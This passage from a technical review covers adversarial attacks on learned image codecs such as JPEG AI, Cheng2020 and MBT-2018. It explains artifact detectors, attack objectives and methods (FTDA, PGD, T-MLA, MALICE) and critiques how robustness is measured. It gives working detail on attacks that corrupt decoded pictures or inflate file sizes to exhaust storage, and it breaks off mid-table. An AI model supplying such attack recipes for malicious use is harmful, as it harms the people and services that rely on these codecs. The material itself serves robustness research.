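A quality score for a whole picture can still be high when everything is fine except a ruined face or an unreadable sign. *JPEG AI Image Compression Visual Artifacts* (Tsereh, Mirgaleev and colleagues, 2024) presents detectors for such local faults. Each detector takes the original, the JPEG AI version and a version from a conventional codec at a comparable bitrate, and looks for the region where JPEG AI does worst relative to the conventional codec.

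The texture detector computes MS-SSIM at every pixel of both compressed versions, keeps only the textured regions and subtracts one map from the other. It then averages the result over windows of 128 pixels. The highest average marks the fault and serves as the confidence score. Other detectors compare edge directions, colour differences, and the legibility of regions where a text-recognition tool has found writing.

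The researchers ran these detectors on about 350,000 photographs from Open Images, with several early versions of JPEG AI at up to five quality settings. None of the photographs contained an adversarial perturbation. People confirmed 46,440 faults: 26,963 in text, 11,932 in texture and 7,545 in colour. About 60% came from the lowest quality setting, but 1,190 came from the highest.

Confirmation was lenient, since three people judged each candidate and one vote against JPEG AI was enough. If both versions were equally good and the judges guessed, a false candidate would pass seven times out of eight. *JPEG AI Image Compression Visual Artifacts Dataset*, by Vatolin, Tsereh and colleagues, describes a 2026 edition with a stricter rule of 12 votes out of 15, which guessing would produce less than 2% of the time. This edition contains 50,370 faults and also covers five other learned codecs, which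 were tested on 3,000 of the photographs.

Tsereh and colleagues also tested how well the detectors and ordinary metrics separated 50 faulty pictures of each type from 50 without that fault. The measure was the area under the ROC curve, which is 1 for perfect separation and 0.5 for guessing:

| Fault | Best detector | PSNR | SSIM | MS-SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texture | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.64 |
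| Colour | 0.83 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Text | 0.88 | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.51 |

The comparison favours the detectors, because the faulty pictures came from a collection assembled with the same detectors. The texture row is still informative, because its detector is built on MS-SSIM and most of its advantage over plain MS-SSIM probably comes from searching for the worst spot instead of averaging over the picture.

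A tester should check C(x) before attributing flaws in C(x') to an attack. If the codec already reproduces the clean photograph poorly, δ will understate how bad the attacked result is, because δ is measured from a low clean fidelity.

Kovalev and colleagues applied versions of the colour and texture detectors to attacked pictures, using JPEG as the conventional codec for texture. Among about 3,000 pictures in which the detectors found something, the colour score correlated with ΔPSNR at up to 0.72. (This is a Pearson correlation according to the text, but a Spearman correlation according to the figure caption.) The texture score had almost no correlation with the other measures, which they attribute to the small size of the test pictures. They conclude that the loss of quality under attack often comes from colour errors.

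The evidence for that is suggestive but limited. Leaving out pictures without detected faults can raise or lower a correlation. A colour error also raises the MSE by itself, so the two scores are bound to correlate somewhat. The original colour detector ignores differences above 8 on the CIEDE2000 scale, a standard measure of colour difference, treating them as outliers. A severe attack could cause larger differences, so a tester should remove this limit before using the detector on attacked pictures.

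A learned codec can change the meaning of a detail while the picture still looks flawless. Hofer and Böhme (2026) call these changes miscompressions in *When the Codec Hallucinates*. In one example, the HiFiC codec at 0.17 bpp removed people from a lawn in Paris. The researchers showed 115 people originals next to compressed versions. The participants rated miscompressed pictures as more likely to cause misunderstandings than other compressed versions of the same scenes, and they more often attributed the differences to deliberate editing. These pictures involved no attack, but an attacker could aim for the same effect, and a few missing people barely change an error score averaged over a million pixels.

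### Averages and badly tuned attacks

An average over pictures can hide failures. When Bychkov and colleagues used I-FGSM to attack the highest-bitrate version of Cheng2020 (anchor), a 2020 codec, ΔPSNR was 11.0 ± 11.9 dB. If the second number is a standard deviation, as it appears to be, a test in which half the pictures were almost unharmed, at −1 dB, and the other half failed, at 23 dB, would give about the same figures. The same attack on one version of HiFiC gave 4.0 ± 0.8 dB, which suggests moderate damage to nearly every picture. A user of the first codec needs to know how often it fails, so a report should include the share of pictures damaged beyond a stated level, as well as the worst cases.

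Averaging over attack settings causes a similar problem. Kovalev and colleagues ran each attack on each codec four times, with different step sizes, numbers of steps and budgets, and averaged the results. A real attacker would keep the most damaging of the four results.

Settings matter because a poorly tuned attack makes a codec look robust. Chen and Ma compared several attacks on one 2018 codec. I-FGSM, PGD and a third attack that uses the signs of gradients reached a ΔPSNR of between 8 and 9 dB. FTDA, which Chen and Ma designed for codecs, and Carlini–Wagner, which they adapted from an attack on classifiers, are slower and use the full gradient. Both did more damage, so testing only with I-FGSM would have underestimated the codec's weakness. Carlini–Wagner did the most damage, but it repeats a run of 1,000 steps for each candidate value of a constant that balances damage against visibility.

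Bychkov and colleagues searched a grid of settings for each codec, then chose presets that worked across many of them. For the MADC family, step sizes from 0.01 to 0.04 were a practical compromise. Such compromises can leave some codecs under too weak an attack. On the largest version of QRes-VAE, I-FGSM has a ΔPSNR of 20.1 dB and PGD has −3.9 dB, although the two methods are nearly identical and did about equally well in Chen and Ma's tests. The 24 dB gap may be due more to the settings than to the codec.

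Some checks are easy to run. Damage should not fall when the attack gets more steps or a larger budget, and it should be much greater than the damage from random noise of the same strength. Chen and Ma found that codecs tend to suppress such noise.

The attack's objective also has to match the score. Chen and Ma used FTDA to push the two reconstructions apart, which is what Δ measures. They found an average ΔPSNR of +11.4 dB on the 2018 hyperprior codec trained for MSE. Bychkov and colleagues used FTDA on the same design to push C(x') away from x', and found a ΔPSNR between −2.6 and −4.0 dB at the four bitrates they tested. Budgets and other settings also differed, so the objective may not explain the whole gap. But Bychkov and colleagues' result doesn't show that the codec resists an attack aimed at Δ.

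### Testing whether a difference is real

A few unusual pictures can make one codec's average better than another's. Bychkov and colleagues check for this with the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the differences between the two codecs' scores on each picture by size and adds up the ranks of those that favour the first codec. If neither codec were better, each difference would be equally likely to favour either, so a very high or very low sum is evidence of a real difference. Comparing the codecs picture by picture removes the variation caused by some pictures being harder than others.

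One study compared 26 codec versions with one another, which makes 26², or 676, comparisons. At the usual threshold of 0.05, about 34 of these would appear significant by chance even if no codec differed from any other. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of comparisons, which lowers it here to about 0.00007. A test with fewer than 14 pictures could never reach that threshold, even if every picture favoured the same codec. Several attacks on one photograph can't be counted as separate pictures, because their results are not independent.

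The same caution applies to choosing a metric. In the study by Jenadeleh and colleagues, the correlation with the viewers' ranking over all 300 pictures was 0.921 for VMAF-neg and 0.903 for GMSD. The difference was not significant under the Meng–Rosenthal–Rubin test, which is designed for correlations that share the same data.

A significant result can still mislead, because the Wilcoxon test uses only the ranks of the differences. Suppose one codec is slightly better than another on 23 of the 24 Kodak photographs but fails completely on the last. The test gives a probability of about 0.00005 in favour of the first codec, which passes even the corrected threshold, though few people would choose that codec. Poor tuning can also mislead. If the attack's step size suits one codec and not the other, the second will look more robust on almost every picture, and adding more pictures will make this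 wrong result more significant.

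## Attacks that spoil the decoded picture

A distortion attack succeeds whether it produces stray colours, blocks of noise or blank patches, so the search can exploit whatever weakness a particular codec has.

### Computing the attack

Suppose the attacker has a photograph x, the codec's weights and a budget of 8/255. A typical attack goes like this:

1. Compress and decompress x once, and keep the result C(x) if the objective needs it.
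2. Add a faint random pattern to x, within the budget. This gives the first version of x'.
3. Pass x' through the analysis transform, the rounding and the synthesis transform to get C(x'). Arithmetic coding is lossless, so the attacker can skip it.
4. Compute the objective, a number that rises with the damage.
5. Work back through the codec to find how each pixel value of x' affects that number.
6. Take a small step in the harmful direction and clip the result, as PGD does.
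7. Repeat steps 3 to 6, often several hundred times, then measure the damage with the real codec.

Step 5 runs into the rounding. By the chain rule, the gradient that reaches the pixels through the codec is

∇L = J_fᵀ · J_Qᵀ · J_gᵀ · v,

where J_f, J_Q and J_g hold the derivatives of the analysis transform, the rounding and the synthesis transform, and v is the gradient of the objective with respect to the decoded picture. Rounding is a staircase, flat almost everywhere, so J_Q is zero and wipes out the whole product.

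The usual remedy is the straight-through estimator, which rounds normally in the forward pass and treats J_Q as the identity matrix in the backward pass. It works because rounded values follow their inputs over larger changes. For example, raising a latent value by 1 raises its rounded value by 1. Another option is to replace rounding with added random noise between −½ and ½, as in training.

Sui, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Reconstruction Distortion of Learned Image Compression with Imperceptible Perturbations*, borrow a third solution from Shin and Song, who devised it for adversarial pictures that survive JPEG. It replaces round(y) with

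round(y) + (y − round(y))³,

which has a slope of 3(y − round(y))². A latent value of 2.1 gets a slope of 0.03 and a value of 2.4 gets 0.48, so the gradient favours values close to a rounding threshold, where a small push can change what the codec stores. The formula also turns 2.4 into 2.064 instead of 2. Small errors like this are why step 7 ends with the real codec. An attack can succeed against the substitute and fail against true rounding.

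### What each objective rewards

Four distances cover most of the published objectives. They are easier to compare after writing the codec's own error on a picture as e(x) = C(x) − x, with δ = x' − x for the perturbation:

| Objective | Distance to maximise | The same distance in terms of errors |
|---|---|---|
| FTDA objective | ‖C(x') − C(x)‖ | ‖δ + e(x') − e(x)‖ |
| Reconstruction | ‖C(x') − x'‖ | ‖e(x')‖ |
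| Added noise | ‖C(x') − C(x) − (x' − x)‖ | ‖e(x') − e(x)‖ |
| Total damage | ‖C(x') − x‖ | ‖δ + e(x')‖ |

In a simple example, the codec reproduces a flat grey patch exactly, so e(x) = 0, and an attacker adds a pattern of ±6 brightness levels to the patch. If the codec smooths the pattern away, the FTDA objective and total damage are both 0, while the other two objectives are both 6 levels. If the codec copies the pattern faithfully, the FTDA objective and total damage are both 6, and the other two are 0. If the codec enlarges the pattern to ±30, the FTDA objective and total damage are both 30, and the other two are 24.

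All four objectives therefore reward a real failure, but each pair also rewards noise that is not a failure. The reconstruction objective rewards noise that the codec removes, and the FTDA objective rewards noise that the attacker added and the codec kept.

The FTDA and added-noise objectives are at their minimum, zero, when x' = x, so the gradient there gives no direction. An attack that starts from the unchanged picture, as I-FGSM normally does, needs a little random noise to take its first step. The other two objectives don't have this problem, because the codec already makes some error on the clean picture.

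Kovalev and colleagues also tried replacing these distances with MS-SSIM, and they tested a brightness-only version of every objective. These versions convert the pictures to a format with one brightness channel and two colour channels, then compare only the brightness channel. Colour errors don't count towards the objective, so the search concentrates on shapes and textures.

Bychkov and colleagues found the reconstruction objective the most damaging, especially when applied to brightness alone. Measured by δSSIM, the brightness-only objective did more damage than the full-colour one on 32 of the 47 codec versions. Most of the exceptions were at higher bitrates. For the lowest-bitrate version of the 2018 hyperprior codec, δSSIM was 0.195 with brightness alone and 0.154 with full colour, compared with 0.036 for the FTDA objective.

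The order reverses under ΔVMAF, where the FTDA objective did more damage than the full-colour reconstruction objective on all 13 codecs in the benchmark. On HiFiC, for example, it averaged 23.3, against 15.6 for the reconstruction objective. Each objective does well on the score that compares the same pair of pictures as the objective itself. Kovalev and colleagues had earlier found the FTDA objective stronger on most metrics, which would make sense if their scores followed the Δ formula.

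The strongest objective depends on what counts as damage. Measuring total damage suits a user who cares about the original scene, and the reconstruction objective suits an archive.

### The first attacks on full-size pictures

Chen and Ma began this line of work with a paper first posted in 2021 and published in a journal in 2023. Earlier attacks on related networks mainly used tiny pictures of digits, some only 28 × 28 pixels. Chen and Ma first found that the 2018 hyperprior codec could fail even without an attack. When they compressed a photograph with it 50 times in a row, visible damage built up, while 50 rounds of JPEG caused nothing similar. Because people often save and share the same picture repeatedly, Chen and Ma wondered what other inputs might disrupt a learned codec, and used adversarial attacks to search for them.

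All eight codecs tested were vulnerable, whatever their network, training loss or quality level. The oldest was a 2016 codec without a hyperprior. InvCompress uses an invertible network, which in principle loses no information before rounding, but its decoder layers can still amplify the rounding error.

Chen and Ma set a threshold on the size of the change. In their main tests it is 40 dB, which corresponds to a mean squared change of 6.5 on the 0–255 scale, or a typical (root-mean-square) change of 2.6 levels.

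The Fast Threshold-constrained Distortion Attack (FTDA) checks the perturbation's mean squared size at each step. If the size is above a threshold, the step only shrinks the perturbation. Otherwise, it increases the difference between the reconstructions of the original and perturbed images. This avoids the Carlini–Wagner attack's slow search for a constant that balances the two goals.

On the 2018 hyperprior codec trained for MSE, the average ΔPSNR of 11.4 dB corresponds to a PSNR of 28.6 dB between the two reconstructions. The typical difference grew from 2.6 levels before compression to 9.5 after. The damage was visible, but the average picture was still recognisable. Chen and Ma then retrained codecs on attacked pictures to reduce this damage.

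### What the attacks hold fixed

Later studies added attacks from image classification and from research on quality metrics. They differ mainly in what they limit:

| Attack | Limit on the change | How it moves |
|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | Largest change to any pixel value | Sign of the gradient |
| PGD | Largest change to any pixel value | Sign of the gradient, from a random start |
| FTDA | Mean squared change | Full gradient |
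| MADC | A chosen measure of the change, held steady | Gradient without the part that would alter that measure |
| SSAH | Changes mostly confined to high frequencies | Gradient steps on fine detail |
| cAdv | Colour shifts only, without added noise | Gradient steps on a colour filter |

MADC comes from a 2008 method for comparing quality metrics, which looks for pictures that one metric rates as equal and another rates as very different. If g is the gradient of the attack's objective and m is the gradient of the measure to hold steady, MADC moves along

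g − (g·m / m·m) m.

When the measure is the squared error between x and x', m points along the perturbation. The attack then rotates the perturbation without lengthening it, so a tiny initial perturbation stays nearly as small. This probably explains why plain MADC has such high ΔPSNR scores in the benchmark and so little effect on SSIM. Other variants also limit the largest change.

The best attack depends on the codec. These are average ΔPSNR values, in dB, from the benchmark by Bychkov and colleagues, all with the reconstruction objective. L∞ marks a cap on the largest change:

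| Codec version | FTDA | FTDA-L∞ | I-FGSM | MADC-L∞ | SSAH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng2020 (anchor), lowest bitrate | −3.6 | −2.7 | −3.7 | −3.7 | −3.5 |
| Cheng2020 (anchor), highest bitrate | 10.0 | −1.8 | 11.0 | 14.7 | 2.7 |
| QRes-VAE, lowest bitrate | 0.2 | 2.7 | −1.5 | −1.5 | 1.1 |
| QRes-VAE, highest bitrate | 22.6 | −1.5 | 20.1 | 2.1 | 4.6 |
| CDC, most affected version | 17.5 | 8.4 | 16.8 | 16.4 | 9.9 |

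The contrast is large only at the highest bitrates. There, QRes-VAE would seem much weaker than Cheng2020 if tested only with FTDA, and much stronger if tested only with MADC-L∞. At the lowest bitrate of Cheng2020, the results of all five attacks are within about 1 dB of one another.

Bychkov and colleagues suggest that this is because MADC-L∞ uses only the signs of the gradient, which might speed up the attack on Cheng2020 but make it too imprecise for QRes-VAE. However, I-FGSM also uses only the signs, and it did almost as much damage to QRes-VAE as FTDA did. The kind of limit, the step size or the number of steps may matter more.

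The results for FTDA with and without the cap suggest the same thing. At the highest bitrates, the cap removed nearly all the damage to both codecs. A limit on the mean squared change lets the attacker concentrate most of the change in a few sensitive places, which a cap on the change to each pixel prevents. The capped version may also have allowed less change overall, so the comparison isn't conclusive.

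PGD's results differ even more between studies. In the benchmark, PGD gave a negative ΔPSNR at every bitrate of the 2018 hyperprior codec, MBT-2018 and the attention version of Cheng2020, so these codecs seemed to suppress its perturbations. Liang and colleagues attacked the same three designs and two recent ones, DCAE and CCA, with 400 steps of PGD on the 24 Kodak photographs. At a budget of 16/255, the average PSNR of the decoded pictures was 9.90 dB.

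That average is too low for the three older codecs to have suppressed the attack. A 16/255 perturbation leaves the input at 24 dB or better. If those three codecs had produced outputs near 24 dB, the average of all five would be above 14 dB even if the other two scored zero.

The attack by Liang and colleagues took very small steps, each a four-hundredth of the budget, or 0.04 of a brightness level. Its objective was the mean squared error of the output, whereas the benchmark used the distance between x' and C(x'). Either difference could affect the result, and the budgets may not match. A poor result for PGD in one study is therefore weak evidence that a codec resists PGD.

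A PSNR of 9.90 dB corresponds to a typical error of 82 levels out of 255. Replacing a picture whose pixel values are spread evenly from black to white with plain mid-grey gives a PSNR of 10.8 dB, so by this measure the average attacked picture was worse than a plain grey image.

### Hiding the change in fine detail or colour

PGD scatters noise over the whole picture, including smooth areas such as skies and walls, where it is easiest to see. Several other attacks are designed to put their changes where people are less likely to notice them.

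Sui and colleagues used the total-damage objective with a penalty for changing the low frequencies, which carry the broad shapes of a picture. The penalty applies the discrete cosine transform to x and x' and compares half of the frequencies. (The paper says that the mask keeps the higher half. Taken literally, that would penalise the fine detail that the attack is supposed to change, so anyone reproducing the method should check which half to use.)

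With a budget of 32/255 on the anchor version of Cheng2020, the penalty raised the MS-SSIM between the clean and attacked inputs from 0.833 to 0.911. With a budget of 64/255, the MS-SSIM rose from 0.682 to 0.828. The attack still worked at the smaller budget, where the decoded pictures had an average PSNR between 5.9 and 12.1 dB across four codecs.

Sui and colleagues judged from eight example pictures that the hyperprior codec and MBT-2018 were more robust than the other two codecs. But MBT-2018's attacked pictures had the lowest average PSNR of the four at both budgets. Sui and colleagues also noticed small square patterns in the perturbations, which might help a defender detect an attack.

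A perturbation hidden in fine detail is less effective against a low-bitrate codec, which discards fine detail first. In tests by Sui and colleagues, the low-quality version of Cheng2020 decoded attacked pictures at 11.6 dB and the high-quality version at 5.4 dB. SSAH, which works only on high frequencies, did much less damage than FTDA to the most vulnerable codecs in the table above.

Kovalev and colleagues included cAdv, which hides an attack by shifting a picture's colours through a filter instead of adding noise. A pixel budget is a poor measure of how visible such a shift is. Changing every value by 10 levels gives a PSNR of 28 dB whether the change is random speckle or a slightly warmer tint, but a viewer might take the tint for a camera setting.

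### T-MLA

The most elaborate attempt at a hidden attack is *T-MLA* (targeted multiscale log-exponential attack), which works on wavelet coefficients. The Haar wavelet transform computes one scaled average and three differences (horizontal, vertical and diagonal) for each block of 2 × 2 pixels, then repeats the process on the averages. Three rounds produce nine bands of differences, from fine to coarse, and one small picture made of averages.

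Simply adding noise to these coefficients would gain nothing. The transform is linear, so the result would be the same as adding some other noise to the pixels. T-MLA instead changes each coefficient w with a noise value n according to

w' = sign(w) · log(exp(|w|) + n) ≈ w + sign(w) · n · exp(−|w|).

The last factor reduces the noise on strong coefficients, which usually belong to edges and outlines. A coefficient near zero receives almost the full noise, one of size 1 receives 37% of it, and one of size 4 receives 2%. With pixel values between 0 and 1, coefficients in the finest bands can't exceed 1, so even the sharpest fine edge receives more than a third of the noise. Coefficients in the coarse bands can reach 4, so the reduction there can be much larger.

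The attack then minimises

|PSNR(C(x'), x) − Q_out| + |PSNR(x', x) − Q_in| + λ · Σ|n|.

Q_in is the desired PSNR of the attacked input, 50 or 55 dB depending on the codec. Q_out is the desired PSNR of the decoded picture, 25 dB in every test. "Targeted" means that the attack aims for these two values, not for a chosen picture or object. The last term keeps most of the noise values at or near zero.

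The researchers tested three codecs on the 24 Kodak photographs and 128 pictures from two other collections, and ran ordinary PGD for comparison:

| Codec | PGD, input → output | T-MLA, input → output | VIF of T-MLA input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng2020 (anchor) | 40.2 → 8.9 dB | 55.8 → 25.0 dB | 0.999 |
| Cheng2020 (attention) | 30.7 → 6.4 dB | 49.1 → 25.2 dB | 0.996 |
| LIC-TCM | 34.4 → 11.0 dB | 54.3 → 25.7 dB | 0.999 |

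Visual information fidelity (VIF) estimates how much of the original's visible information survives, with 1 meaning all of it. T-MLA's inputs are clearly closer to the originals. PGD did far more damage, but it was not set to stop at 25 dB, so the table compares a faint perturbation that does moderate damage with a stronger one that does severe damage. To find out which method is better, the researchers would have to match either the inputs or the outputs.

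On Cheng2020 (anchor), APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, lowered the output to 25.2 dB with an input of 42.1 dB. T-MLA did similar damage with an input about 13 dB better. But plain PGD lowered the output to 8.9 dB with an input only 2 dB worse than APGD's, which suggests that APGD was badly tuned.

The type of damage also differs. T-MLA's decoded pictures have an average SSIM between 0.96 and 0.97, which is high for a PSNR of 25 dB. Most of each picture probably looks normal, with the damage concentrated in a few places. In one example, it appears mainly on a sports player's arm. An error of 143 levels on 1% of the pixels would be enough to bring an otherwise perfect picture down to 25 dB.

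On the Kodak photographs, the attacks did more damage to smoother pictures. The correlation between a picture's complexity and its relative loss of VIF was −0.63 for Cheng2020 (anchor) and −0.68 for LIC-TCM. On the other two collections it was only −0.24, even after the researchers dropped the 10% of pictures that combined low complexity with little damage. Those pictures contradict the trend, so the correlation would probably be weaker with them included.

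The attack was slow, taking about 20 minutes per Kodak photograph against Cheng2020 (anchor) on a data-centre graphics card, or roughly 48,000 steps at the stated speed.

### Are the changes really invisible?

Papers on distortion attacks routinely call their perturbations imperceptible, but the size of the changes varies enormously. The typical change here is again the root-mean-square change to a pixel value, in levels out of 255:

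| Attack | PSNR of input | Typical change | PSNR of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sui and colleagues, 64/255 | 15.0–17.6 dB | 34–45 | 5.7–7.1 dB |
| Sui and colleagues, 32/255 | 19.9–22.5 dB | 19–26 | 5.9–12.1 dB |
| PGD by Liang and colleagues, 16/255 | at least 24 dB | up to 16 | 9.9 dB |
| PGD in *T-MLA* | 30.7–40.2 dB | 2.5–7.5 | 6.4–11.0 dB |
| FTDA by Chen and Ma | 40 dB | 2.6 | 28.6 dB, between reconstructions |
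| T-MLA | 49.1–55.8 dB | 0.4–0.9 | 25.0–25.7 dB |

Sui and colleagues call their perturbations "almost imperceptible", which is hard to accept when the typical change is 19 levels or more. Liang and colleagues assume the cap keeps their perturbations invisible and don't report any metric scores for the attacked inputs. With a cap of 16/255, the attack can add visible grain to smooth areas.

Smaller budgets can also cause severe damage. PGD reduced the decoded picture from Cheng2020 (anchor) to 8.9 dB with an input at 40.2 dB, a typical change of only 2.5 levels. Most people would struggle to see that change in an ordinary photograph, especially without the original next to it. This is better evidence of a hidden and destructive attack than the results at 16/255, although it concerns a codec from 2020.

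T-MLA's perturbations are fainter still, and the researchers checked them with two further metrics that use trained neural networks. One of these, LPIPS, averaged 0.0028 on the Kodak photographs, below the 0.01 that the researchers take as the limit of visibility. PGD scored 0.545, but this comparison exaggerates T-MLA's advantage. Its PGD inputs were 33.3 dB worse than T-MLA's, compared with 15.7 dB worse in the main results for the same codec, so it must have used a much noisier PGD attack.

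T-MLA's changes may be too faint to survive being saved as an 8-bit image, because rounding erases any change smaller than half a level. On two of the three codecs, the typical change is about half a level or slightly less. The published algorithm keeps the attacked picture x' within the valid brightness range but doesn't round it to whole levels. A tester should save x' as an 8-bit file and reload it before measuring the damage.

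These three papers base their claims of invisibility on budgets, metrics and example pictures, not on tests with viewers. The right test depends on who might notice. A moderator who sees only the upload may mistake slight grain for camera noise. Someone with both versions can flick between them, as viewers did in the compression study by Jenadeleh and colleagues, and will notice much smaller changes. Software may detect even smaller ones. PGD leaves obvious traces in the fine wavelet bands of flat areas. T-MLA leaves far fewer, but its developers didn't test it against a detector.

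## Attacks that inflate the file

The file's size depends on the latent values and on the probabilities that the entropy model assigns to them. An attacker who wants to inflate the file can therefore ignore the synthesis transform and compute the gradient of the estimated bit count with respect to the pixels. Rounding blocks this gradient, as before, and the attacker can replace it with the same substitutes.

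### What an unlikely value costs

Suppose the entropy model expects a latent value in a patch of smooth sky to be close to zero. Its prediction is a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.3. The probability of storing the whole number k is the area under the curve between k − ½ and k + ½, and the cost is −log₂ of that probability. The last column gives the costs for a less certain prediction:

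| Stored value | Bits, standard deviation 0.3 | Bits, standard deviation 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.145 | 2.9 |
| 1 | 4.4 | 3.0 |
| 2 | 21.7 | 3.2 |
| 3 | 54.5 | 3.6 |

A confident prediction saves nearly 3 bits when it is right but can add 50 when it is wrong, so an attacker needs to disturb only a few values. If one zero in 20 becomes a 2 under the narrow curve, the average code length rises from 0.145 to 1.2 bits, more than eightfold.

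Real coders limit the damage in the far tails because their probability tables are finite. The documentation for TensorFlow's *tfc.distributions.upper_tail* describes cutting each curve off where only a small chosen probability remains outside. An Elias gamma code handles anything beyond the cut-off, and its length grows slowly, taking 2⌊log₂ n⌋ + 1 bits for a whole number n. CompressAI, an open-source library that many robustness studies use, leaves a probability of one in a billion outside by default, according to InterDigital's *compressai.entropy_models*. That puts the cut-off about 6.1 standard deviations from the mean, or at 1.8 in the example, so a 3 would need an escape code. If a coder stores probabilities as 16-bit fractions, no table entry can take more than 16 bits, so the 2 takes fewer bits than the formula suggests.

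The estimated and actual sizes can therefore differ most on attacked pictures, and a tester should state which one a result uses.

JPEG AI has about one latent value per pixel, so if every value needed the longer, 17-bit escape code, those codes alone would take about 17 bits per pixel. Ordinary photographs stay far below this rate, but escape codes by themselves don't guarantee a small file.

### MALICE

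In *MALICE*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2022) considered an attacker who wants to fill a device's storage or clog its connection with ordinary-looking pictures. At each step, their white-box attack changes each pixel value by about one brightness level in the direction that raises the total estimated bits for the latent and the hyperprior. It scales the whole perturbation down whenever it exceeds the budget. The attack runs for at most 600 steps and stops early after 20 without progress.

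The budget allows a typical change of 7 levels out of 255, which gives the attacked input a PSNR of about 31 dB. These changes are nearly three times as large as those in Chen and Ma's main tests, though Liu and colleagues call them imperceptible.

The researchers attacked six codecs at six quality levels each, using the 24 Kodak photographs. These are the average bitrates, in bpp, at the two ends of the range:

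| Codec | Lowest quality, clean → attacked | Highest quality, clean → attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Factorised codec, without a hyperprior | 0.12 → 0.20 | 0.97 → 2.46 |
| 2018 hyperprior codec | 0.13 → 0.59 | 0.94 → 6.16 |
| MBT-2018 without its context model | 0.12 → 0.59 | 0.91 → 19.21 |
| MBT-2018 | 0.11 → 6.23 | 0.89 → 15.11 |
| Cheng2020 (anchor) | 0.12 → 0.72 | 0.81 → 15.98 |
| Cheng2020 (attention) | 0.12 → 0.33 | 0.81 → 6.95 |

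The largest relative increase was for MBT-2018 at its lowest quality, where a file grew by a factor of 56, from 5.5 to 306 kilobytes. The largest files came from MBT-2018 without its context model at the second-highest quality, where the bitrate rose from 0.66 to 21.67 bpp. At that rate, a photograph that takes 1.18 megabytes uncompressed takes 1.07 megabytes compressed. A ratio can be large simply because the clean file is small, so a test should report both sizes.

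Files from the factorised codec, which uses fixed probabilities for each type of latent value, grew least at every quality level. Liu and colleagues then built a more robust codec based on it.

At the lowest quality, the attack hardly changed the decoded pictures. MBT-2018's average PSNR against the clean original rose slightly, from 28.09 to 28.14 dB. At the highest quality, it fell from 37.0 to 32.0 dB, but the attacked input itself had a PSNR of only about 31 dB against the original. Most of the loss therefore probably comes from the perturbation surviving compression, as Liu and colleagues also explain. The exception is Cheng2020 (anchor), whose PSNR at the highest quality fell from 36.7 to 20.9 dB, with visible damage, although the attack targeted only file size.

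Random noise of the same strength as the attacks made files at most 1.5% larger at the lowest quality, but 14% to 38% larger at the highest. Some of the growth under attack at high quality therefore occurs because a noisier picture takes more space to store.

For the black-box attack, Liu and colleagues built a surrogate called DCT-Net. Its fixed layers reproduce JPEG's cosine transform and quantisation table, so only a small entropy model needs training. They trained five copies for different JPEG quality settings, computed a perturbation on each, and ran the perturbed images through the real codecs. The most effective of the five perturbations increased file sizes by 16% to 95%, depending on the codec and quality level. An attacker who can see the size of the compressed file could find the most effective one with five uploads.

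The 95% increase again came from MBT-2018 at its highest quality, where random noise alone added 36%. The attack is much weaker than the white-box version. Liu and colleagues chose DCT-Net as the surrogate because it is quick to train and run, though they expected a modern learned codec to work better.

### Attacking size and quality together

An attacker may want to make the file larger and the picture worse. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Learning-based Image Compression Against Rate-Distortion Attacks*, combined the two aims by maximising

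γ_r · R(x') + γ_d · D(x'),

where R is the bitrate, D is the distortion, and the attacker chooses the weights γ_r and γ_d. A negative γ_d would inflate the file while keeping the picture good. They tested six settings, from size alone to distortion alone with four mixtures in between.

The attacks also differ in what the attacker knows about the compression level. The specific-ratio attack (SRDA) targets one known level, while the agnostic-ratio attack (ARDA) has to find a single picture that works at all six levels of a codec. ARDA adds up the six objectives and keeps adjusting their weights, giving the most weight to the level where the attack has had the least effect.

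The tests covered eight codecs and the Kodak photographs. The budget was 0.001, apparently as a mean squared change on a scale from 0 to 1, which would mean a typical change of 8 levels and an input PSNR of 30 dB. Once the perturbation reached this limit, the attack ran for another 64 steps. The increases below are averages over all six settings and all six compression levels:

| Codec | Added bpp, level known | Added bpp, level unknown | Added MSE, level known | Added MSE, level unknown |
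|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ballé2016, without a hyperprior | 0.30 | 0.21 | 2,158 | 119 |
| 2018 hyperprior codec | 1.66 | 0.47 | 522 | 79 |
| MBT-2018 | 8.52 | 1.16 | 649 | 72 |
| Cheng2020 (attention) | 1.53 | 0.50 | 434 | 96 |
| Song2021, variable rate | 1.84 | 0.72 | 1,796 | 194 |
| HiFi-VRIC, variable rate | 7.64 | 5.25 | 311 | 137 |
| Zou2022 | 12.50 | 1.43 | 180 | 76 |
| LIC-TCM | 3.94 | 0.46 | 1,427 | 140 |

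These averages include attacks that gave no weight to file size, so they understate the worst growth. When the attack targeted file size alone, Zou2022 averaged 20.0 bpp and MBT-2018 averaged 13.7 bpp. Wu and colleagues attribute most of the growth to the hyperprior.

If the MSE columns measure distortion against the clean original, the perturbation itself could account for up to 65 of each figure. That would be most of the increase for several codecs when the attacker doesn't know the compression level.

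Ballé2016 had the smallest increase in file size and the largest in distortion, and Zou2022 had the reverse. Eight codecs are too few to establish a general trade-off, but ranking codecs by one kind of damage can't replace ranking them by the other. Wu and colleagues judged Cheng2020 the best overall, although it didn't come first on either measure.

Mixed attacks can also reduce picture quality more than either pure attack does. Song2021 and LIC-TCM lost the most quality when the objective included some weight on file size, so testing with only the two pure attacks would have missed their worst results. Distortion attacks tend to ruin small areas, while attacks on size increase the number of bits used over much of the picture.

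Not knowing the compression level weakened the attack on every codec. Among the codecs with large increases, HiFi-VRIC had the smallest relative drop in added bitrate, from 7.64 to 5.25 bpp. It is a variable-rate codec that uses one set of basic weights for all its quality levels, so the levels may share weaknesses. The other codecs, except Song2021, use separately trained weights for each level.

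JPEG AI is in between, with four sets of weights and finer adjustments within each. A perturbation might therefore work throughout the range of one set but weaken when the encoder switches to another. Wu and colleagues didn't test JPEG AI, so their results don't confirm this.

### Growth in later tests

A third study, NIC-RobustBench, found the same weakness in MBT-2018. The three studies used different budgets and attack settings, so the weakness is unlikely to be an accident of tuning.

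Files can grow even when the attacker cares only about quality. Kovalev and colleagues noticed this in their JPEG AI tests and attribute it to the noisier structure of attacked pictures. The later benchmark by Bychkov and colleagues shows how much the effect depends on bitrate. With the reconstruction objective, JPEG AI 7.1 added these amounts on average:

| Version | Lowest bitrate | Highest bitrate |
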